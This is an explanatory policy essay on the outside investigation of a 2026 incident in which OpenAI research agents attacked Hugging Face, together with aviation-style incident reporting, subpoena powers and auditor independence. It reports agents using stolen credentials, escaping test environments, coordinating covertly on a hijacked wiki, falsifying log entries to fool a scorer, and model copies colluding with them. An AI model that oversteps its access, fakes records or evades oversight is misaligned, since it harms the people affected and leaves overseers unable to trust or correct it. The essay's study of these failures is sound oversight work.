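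A second case soon showed what an investigation that excluded wider patterns could miss. On 4 September, nine days after the investigators published, other researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a message board. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, agents began posting on the site, a dormant wiki for software developers, on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Most of this happened before the date range that OpenAI had set for the three investigators. The other researchers did not need OpenAI's permission, presumably because anyone can read the edits on a public wiki.

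METR already had reason to suspect a pattern. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information for the report. The count includes only incidents that METR could document, so readers can't use it to estimate how often agents misbehave or to judge which company's agents are worst.

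### Redactions, edits and a separate report

The investigators secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

The investigators tried to make these removals visible. Where OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the cut. The investigators also stated on the cover that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it, the investigators could no longer have made that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing, though not what it was.

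Some of the marked cuts are significant. OpenAI removed context on how it had trained and used the research model, which bears directly on where the behaviour came from. The investigators quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 such passages, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI said this was to protect its intellectual property.

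OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outsiders cannot tell whether these edits made the report more accurate or just gentler. When Boeing disagrees with the NTSB, its submission goes into a public file. OpenAI could have published its comments in the same way.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The effect may have been small, since the published report is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers cannot measure it. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing a pressure that many reviewers would not have mentioned.

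OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It was less than half as long as the investigators' 91-page report but touched on the full two months. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but they had not seen its report before publication or checked its claims. Anyone who read both reports could easily have assumed that METR vouched for OpenAI's too.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that overlapped with this one. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and could see internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Deeper access helped the reviewers find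 serious flaws in the system, but the public could check less of the result.

### Logs that the agents could reach

The agents had tampered with some of the logs, which investigators normally treat as reliable evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries that showed one action when the agent had taken another.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had human readers in mind. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find. The automated search behind the 7% figure also missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the true share is probably higher.

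Agents could have altered the message board record before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the record. In the transcripts up to 13 July, the investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the record much. They could not check the following six days because those transcripts were out of scope. This limit also weakened the evidence for the period they were allowed to study, because agents could have changed earlier messages during those six days.

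The outside investigators found a good way to test whether OpenAI had given them everything. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If the transcripts had lacked the source of one message in twenty, a sample of 100 would have included at least one such message more than 99% of the time. The investigators concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would have had trouble removing transcripts without leaving messages that matched no transcript.

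Many transcripts still had small gaps, and the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In September, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' working environments, which erased recent activity. Some transcripts also ended early for reasons they could not determine. This looks more like poor record-keeping than deliberate destruction, although someone who could inspect OpenAI's systems directly would be better able to judge.

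A developer can reduce both problems by copying each log entry, as it appears, to a separate system that the agents cannot reach. It could also send an outside body an hourly digital fingerprint of the logs (a short code that changes if anyone alters them), which would make later deletions obvious. A fingerprint cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded, so the copy has to come from a part of the system that the agents do not control.

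### An OpenAI model as research assistant

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. Its output came to well over a thousand pages.

Some of its mistakes were ordinary. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors, and they expect that others remain.

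The model's bias in favour of the agents is more worrying. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look innocent. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the episode again, its output suggested that the first summary might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change.

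Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no example of this but doubted they would have caught one. Other copies of the model had just cooperated with agents in activity that the copies recognised as outside their instructions, and the model was now reading detailed accounts of how they had done it.

Without it, though, the investigators could not have reported nearly as quickly. Investigators in a similar position could put the same questions to models from several developers and read a random sample of the transcripts themselves. The sample would have to be random because a model that overlooks deception will also leave deceptive episodes out of the extracts it recommends. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than it seems, especially if they were trained on similar data and miss the same things.

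The investigators reduced the harm from these problems by describing them at length. They introduced OpenAI's unverified statements with "OpenAI stated that", and said they were less sure about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

### What METR wants investigators to have

In its July proposal, which The Decoder summarized, METR asked for much more than OpenAI gave it.

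| What METR wants | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and none from after 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
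| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

Running the model matters because a transcript shows only what an agent did once. To learn whether the agents would have attacked a hospital as readily as Hugging Face, an investigator would have to put the same model in a simulated version of that situation many times and count how often it attacked. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been sensible security, but it meant that nobody could run the most informative experiment.

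Searching the training data could show whether agents had often cheated in similar ways during training and received high scores for it, which would make the training a likely cause. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would provide the strongest evidence of a cause, but it could be very expensive for a large model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The July and August work was an investigation of this narrower kind.

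METR went further in October, in a proposal for assessing unreleased models. It wrote that outside researchers would ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions has. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

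The new redaction terms are better in one respect. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI will also choose which of its staff Apollo can speak to, so Apollo may never interview the employees whose accounts would be most awkward for OpenAI.

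### Two views of the precedent

Wijk and colleagues call their work "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's spokesperson also described the collaboration as an important precedent for the industry. OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access while its own inquiry was still going on. It provided over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and kept adding data when they asked for it. Platformer notes that American law did not require OpenAI to publish this level of detail.

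Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted the scope of a plane crash investigation in this way, according to Fortune. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

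Wildeford's comparison is fair on scope, since no airline can tell the NTSB to study the descent but ignore the landing. It is weaker on the handling of evidence, because public investigators also rely heavily on the manufacturer. An air accident board might have needed OpenAI's engineers to explain the logs, as METR did, but it would have decided for itself which logs to ask about.

The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The investigators were not allowed to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the report can't show that OpenAI handled it well. Whether the investigation sets a good precedent depends on what other developers copy. Outsiders will learn a lot if developers provide unredacted transcripts and allow repeat visits. But developers could also call an investigation independent while limiting it to a seven-day window and excluding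 questions about their own conduct.

### Consent, subpoenas and a duty to preserve

Lawmakers could give investigators two powers that METR lacked. A subpoena is a court-enforceable order to produce evidence or testify. A duty to preserve requires a company to keep relevant records even before anyone asks for them. The table compares how each could have helped the Hugging Face investigation.

| Question | Consent, on the 2026 terms | With a subpoena | With a duty to preserve |
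|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agents organise the attack? | Answered in detail | Answered, perhaps more slowly | Protects the logs from later loss |
| What happened in OpenAI's systems after 13 July? | Out of scope | Logs and testimony could show it | Keeps those logs until somebody asks |
| Had similar things happened before? | Out of scope | Earlier records could show it | Helps only if the duty already applied |
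| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope | Training records could suggest causes | Keeps the data and earlier versions of the model |
| Would the agents have done worse? | Out of scope, and the main model was locked | Doubtful without a right to run tests | Keeps a copy of the model to test |
| What did the agents do in the erased periods? | Lost | Still lost | Still lost, unless the company must also record it |

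A subpoena would have helped investigators most in examining OpenAI's own conduct. They could have asked when staff first learned of the message boards, who decided not to disclose the German website, and what the security team knew between 13 and 20 July. OpenAI might have gone to court to narrow the demand, but it could not have avoided the subject by leaving it off a list. The investigators would also have had less reason to fear losing access next time if their report was harsh.

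A subpoena may not be enough to let investigators run experiments on a model. It ordinarily covers testimony and existing material, while testing a model means creating new evidence on the company's own computers. A law would probably have to explicitly give investigators the right to run tests and require the developer to keep the model runnable.

A subpoena also cannot recover records that nobody kept, as with Boeing's missing records for the Alaska Airlines door plug. Boeing's chief executive had promised "100% complete transparency", but Fortune (2024) reported that workers had used two record-keeping systems, which may have caused confusion about how they did the job.

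The same accident shows why timing matters. Rogue Valley Times' *Alaska Airlines flight* reports that the cockpit voice recorder held only the most recent two hours of sound and that nobody disconnected it after the landing, so it had recorded over everything by the time investigators reached it. A duty to preserve evidence would have required the airline to pull the circuit breaker. The resets at OpenAI are a harder problem because they erased evidence of the agents' activity while the agents were still running, before anyone knew there was an incident to investigate. Only a requirement to record continuously, outside the agents' reach, would have saved that evidence.

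Forcing companies to hand over evidence has drawbacks. The METR team arrived 16 days after the attack ended and published within a month of arriving, whereas the NTSB typically takes at least a year. OpenAI raised the investigators' data-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and its researchers answered questions during what must have been a terrible few weeks. Companies that receive a subpoena tend to reply through lawyers, who have good reason to answer only what is asked.

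Investigators could first ask a company to cooperate and order it to comply only if it refuses. Under that approach, OpenAI would have had a reason to agree to wider terms in July, since refusing might only have delayed the questions. But an engineer who talks freely to a nonprofit may be much more careful with an official who can compel answers, particularly if a prosecutor or the engineer's employer could later read them.

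## Keeping fact-finding apart from punishment

Aviation has long tried to give people like that engineer less reason to be guarded with safety investigators. Its laws limit how courts and regulators can use what people tell those investigators.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying, "Blame is the enemy of safety." Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude on a confusing chart and recovers in time. She may be the only person who knows. If she could lose her licence by admitting the mistake, she has good reason to keep quiet, and other pilots will go on using the chart. If the authorities promise not to use her account against her, they give up the chance to punish one mistake but may prevent several others.

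Some operators make a similar promise to their own staff. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes companies whose safety departments usually don't pass what people tell them to line managers or let it be used in disciplinary proceedings.

### Three laws and what they leave open

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. That objective alone does not stop a court from reading the investigators' work. More specific rules in the Annex and in national laws provide that protection.

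| Rule | What it protects | What courts can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' opinions | Any of these, if a national authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations |
| 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), United States | The NTSB's report, including the probable cause, in civil suits for damages | The investigators' factual reports and their testimony about facts. The section does not mention criminal trials |
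| Health and Care Act 2022, England | Unpublished material that the health investigators hold, and their reports in most legal and disciplinary cases | Whatever the High Court releases, and the hospital's own records |

American lawyers can easily work around section 1154(b). They give the NTSB's factual reports to their own expert and ask what caused the crash. The expert may well reach the same conclusion as the board but can't cite it. So the section keeps few facts from a jury. It mainly stops the board's reputation from deciding the lawsuit, so board members can write a finding without thinking about who will have to pay.

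Annex 13 lets each country decide how final reports may be used. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the family of a man killed in a vintage biplane wanted to use the British investigators' report against the pilot. The government and the airlines' trade association warned that this could harm future investigations, but the Court of Appeal admitted the report as evidence. European rules from 2010 restrict the use of information from major air accident investigations, but they include a balancing test like the one in Annex 13. *Robot Accident Investigation* therefore overstates the rules when it says that nobody may use this information to punish individuals or sue companies.

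The strongest of the three laws protects the work of England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines failures in patient care. HSSIB can require hospital staff to answer questions, and anyone who improperly discloses their answers commits an offence. The High Court can order disclosure, but must first weigh the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses. Even a coroner investigating a death needs a High Court order to get the material. HSSIB can also disclose material itself if patients face a serious and continuing risk.

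### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised lenient treatment, but many pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

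In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes once flying through the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, when the controller had told him to remain clear. Nobody was in danger that day, but the same misunderstanding could kill people in busier airspace.

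A pilot writes her name and contact details on a strip attached to her incident report. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the account and may phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and sends it back to her without keeping a copy, so a subpoena can no longer get her name from NASA. It also removes the names, the exact date and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

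The stamped strip is useful if the FAA finds out about the event in some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve an accident or a crime, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
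- She sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice without removing the names. The FAA's promise also binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger can still sue her.

A proposal in England may test how much it matters which organisation houses the investigators. In 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects and can prosecute hospitals. HSSIB's legal protections could survive the move, but a nurse would then give her confidential account to part of the organisation that might prosecute her employer. American pilots were reluctant to accept a similar arrangement in 1975.

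### Does protection bring in more reports?

Regulators tend to think incident reporting improves safety. Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls it "enormously effective" and credits it with part of the fall in deaths since the 1970s. This opinion is informed, but aircraft, engines and training also improved greatly over the same period.

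Denmark offers more direct evidence. Until 2001 its air traffic controllers could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines and government agencies, the controllers filed 980 reports the following year.

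The increase probably overstates the effect of the protection, because the new law also made reporting compulsory and controllers began to report many minor events that they might previously have ignored. It is fairer to compare only the cases in which two aircraft came too close together. Reports of those roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. But that rise still combines the effects of the protection and the new duty to report, and there was no similar country without the law to compare with.

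Punishment seems to reduce reporting. Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, writes that controllers' incident reports fell by half in the year after the prosecution. This is again a single before-and-after comparison.

The evidence from computer security is about companies rather than individuals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that companies and insurers who fear liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide what investigators find. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage written reports, because customers who sue might obtain them.

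Protection from punishment therefore probably brings in more reports, though nobody can say confidently how many more. Showing that the extra reports prevent accidents is even harder. A pilot has most to gain from filing when she thinks radar has already detected her violation, so some of the reports that protection attracts will describe events the authorities could have discovered anyway.

### Who draws the line?

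Nearly every scheme withdraws its protection from serious misconduct. European aviation law, for example, excludes wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Somebody has to decide whether a particular person's behaviour was serious enough to lose protection.

Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that better definitions cannot settle where the line falls between an honest mistake and culpable conduct. Words like "negligent" and "reckless" express a judgement about an act, and a colleague, a manager and a prosecutor may judge the same act differently. He therefore wants people to ask who gets to draw the line, whether they understand the work, and how well the law protects safety information from the courts.

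In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took a paralysing agent from a hospital cabinet instead of a sedative, overlooked several warnings and gave it to a patient, who died. Vaught admitted the mistake immediately, and prosecutors later used her statements against her. Her lawyers said that nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinet's safeguards, as she had done. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

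Many nurses thought that the jury had punished an honest mistake and that colleagues would now hide their own. But a patient had died, and missing several warnings in a row is hard to excuse. A panel of nurses would have better understood how normal the override was, but they might also have been too ready to forgive a mistake they could imagine making themselves.

Bereaved people often object that protecting witnesses denies them justice. Action against Medical Accidents, a British patients' charity, criticised the secrecy around HSSIB's evidence because families could not see what staff had said about their relatives' care. Supporters of the secrecy reply that the original medical records remain available and that prosecutors can investigate for themselves. This only partly answers the objection, because a family may be unable to afford an expert and the law may withhold the account they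 most want.

Dekker argues that accountability does not have to mean punishment. He would have those responsible tell the people they hurt what happened, ask them what they need and help to repair the harm. Some families want an explanation and a change in practice more than a conviction, but an apology will not satisfy those who want someone in prison.

Protection from punishment can also help an operator's managers. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline could avoid a fine if it reported a violation and fixed it at once. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several more days, and its FAA supervisor let it. The FAA sought a large fine only after two of its own inspectors complained.

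Prosecution often fails to reach senior managers either. Vaught's employer did not tell the medical examiner about the drug error, but prosecutors charged only Vaught. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes Boeing's culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions, even though the wider industry emphasizes safety.

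It would therefore make sense to protect an individual's account more strongly than a company's conduct. An engineer who admits that she disconnected an alarm could keep her job and licence, while the company would still have to pay for the harm and hand over its ordinary records. She would still face some pressure, because her employer would prefer that she said nothing.

### Five investigations at once

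OpenAI had no such protection when it let outsiders examine the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Several authorities were soon asking about the same events.

The states acted first. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls. California opened an investigation in September. By 1 October it had issued a subpoena, and Iowa's attorney general was leading a coalition of 15 states seeking information, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility"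 to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September through a subcommittee he chairs. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent 16 detailed questions and set a deadline of 1 October. OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to its own investigation and the report it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

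The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, an inquiry that began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. It had not then said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent legally binding demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to send others to third parties (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and the agency also wanted executives to testify under oath, according to Axios reporting relayed by The News International (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The News International article also says that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when agents they direct in security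 tests hack somebody.

OpenAI's lawyers also had other cases to consider. In June a different group of states had demanded documents about user data, advertising and the safety of minors, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. The day before the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over young people's safety and mental health (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Neither matter concerned Hugging Face, but a company facing that many opponents will be careful about everything it writes down.

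### What the overlap does to candour

Hawley relied heavily on the report by METR and Redwood's researchers, who could write it because OpenAI had let them in. He quoted it two weeks after its publication, complained that OpenAI had removed important details, and accused the company of knowing about its agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the report did not establish when OpenAI knew. Hawley may have had other grounds, but another developer's lawyers could still reasonably conclude that inviting investigators in will supply material for accusations against their client.

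They could also conclude the opposite. OpenAI had limited what the investigators could ask about its own conduct, which was one of the things Hawley wanted to know about. If it had answered those questions in August, Hawley might not have needed to ask some of his.

A regulator's inquiry may also draw in the investigators. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reported that the FTC was expected to examine METR as part of its probe. The agency may only want to know what METR learned, but METR's team had interviewed OpenAI researchers, and no equivalent of section 1154(b) covers its report or notes. The next researcher METR approaches may ask who else will hear her answers, and METR cannot promise to keep them confidential.

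A promise from one agency would not help her much. Suppose the FTC, California, the coalition of states, a Senate committee and a private plaintiff each have an independent 15% chance of using her words against her or her employer. The chance that at least one will is 56%, and it falls only to 48% if the FTC promises not to. These numbers are invented, but they show why the FAA's bargain with pilots is hard to copy. The FAA could offer pilots something valuable because it controlled the penalty they feared most.

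Congress could bind all of them with a single law. It did something similar with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which keeps certain hospital safety reports out of most state and federal court cases. Ordinary patient records remain available to the courts.

Such a law would not need to protect OpenAI's logs, because the entries in an existing log stay the same whoever reads them. The danger is that a company decides to record less, which a duty to record and preserve evidence would address.

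### Proposals for AI incident reports

In August 2026, contributors from Cisco, Hugging Face, Nvidia and other companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), partly modelled on NASA's system. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way to collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and learn from them without assigning blame. Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

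SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, so it cannot offer the immunity that leads pilots to file reports. A member that published an honest account within 30 days could give prosecutors and plaintiffs early evidence against it. Accascina supports the idea but criticises the proposal for giving no public institution the role that NASA plays in ASRS. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public, and he does not want the company involved to decide alone what is safe to publish.

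A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a harder problem in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft that strays, whether or not its pilot reports it, while the public often learns about an AI incident only when the developer chooses to disclose it. Immunity gives a company little reason to report an incident if it expects nobody to find out. It would probably work better alongside inspections and penalties for concealment, which would make it risky not to report.

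The opposite approach is to send reports to the authorities that enforce the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could act on the problems that a reporting system uncovers. This speeds up action on known dangers, but fewer companies may report them voluntarily.

Michael Chatzipanagiotis's article *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities, according to the summary in *Beyond Training*. The AI Act currently has providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, which also enforce the Act. Providers therefore report to a body that can punish them, much as American pilots did in 1975.

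The mildest version of decoupling would stop authorities from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs. A stronger version would waive the fine for anyone who reported promptly, as the FAA does. The strongest would also protect the company from claims by the people it harmed, which ASRS has never done.

Aviation's exclusions suggest where protection from punishment should end. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met the ASRS conditions, because it caused real damage and may have broken criminal law. The hypothetical three-day monitoring outage, which apparently did no harm, would fit them well. The engineer who noticed it could have reported it to an outside body without risking her job or a fine for her employer, provided nobody had disconnected the monitoring tool on purpose.

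## Who chooses and pays a private reviewer

The outside body that receives an engineer's report may depend on her employer for income. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that this kind of arrangement can work very badly and that a different one can help considerably.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Government inspections had failed to control pollution in Gujarat, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state's regulator.

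The court saw the conflict of interest and tried to limit it. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could withdraw it if they filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these safeguards did little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more work. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

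The researchers and the regulator tried a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
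- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

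Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check figures. Auditors even overstated pollution at some very clean plants, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a plausible number than to measure.

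False reports were more common for particles than for pollutants overall. Across all the pollutants in the study, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from a research network to which the economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants also strongly influenced the average, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

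The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was just over. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

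### What made the auditors honest?

The experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. It did not test random assignment without back-checks, or a central pool with plants still choosing their auditors.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked just by attracting more honest firms. It also suggests that the higher pay did not work just by giving firms more money to do a good job, since they could have spent that money at the plants they audited under the old rules too.

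The bonus seems to have helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after colleges started back-checking there.

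Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. An auditor with a higher flat fee and no back-checks could take the money and keep inventing numbers. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer expects to make $10 million from a client over the coming years, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. The harsh report then costs the reviewer $5 million on average. If a falsely mild report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and the reviewer would then lose a licence worth $30 million, the mild report costs $1.5 million on average, so a reviewer who cares only about money will write the mild one.

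If back-checks raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the mild report costs the reviewer $6 million, more than the honest, harsh one. If someone other than the company under review assigns the reviewer for a fixed term, the harsh report costs the reviewer nothing, and even a small chance of discovery is enough to make the mild report more expensive.

Under this model, reviewers of AI developers may be harder to keep honest than pollution auditors. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so its certificate to audit was worth much more than any one client. A firm that reviews only one AI developer would lose about as much by losing that client as by losing its licence. Back-checks alone will then keep the firm honest only if a false report is more likely to be discovered than an honest one is to get the firm dismissed.

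There would also be fewer reports to check. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 11% chance of avoiding a back-check on all of them. A reviewer who writes two reports a year and falsifies both would have a 64% chance, so someone would need to recheck a much larger share of AI reviews, perhaps all of them.

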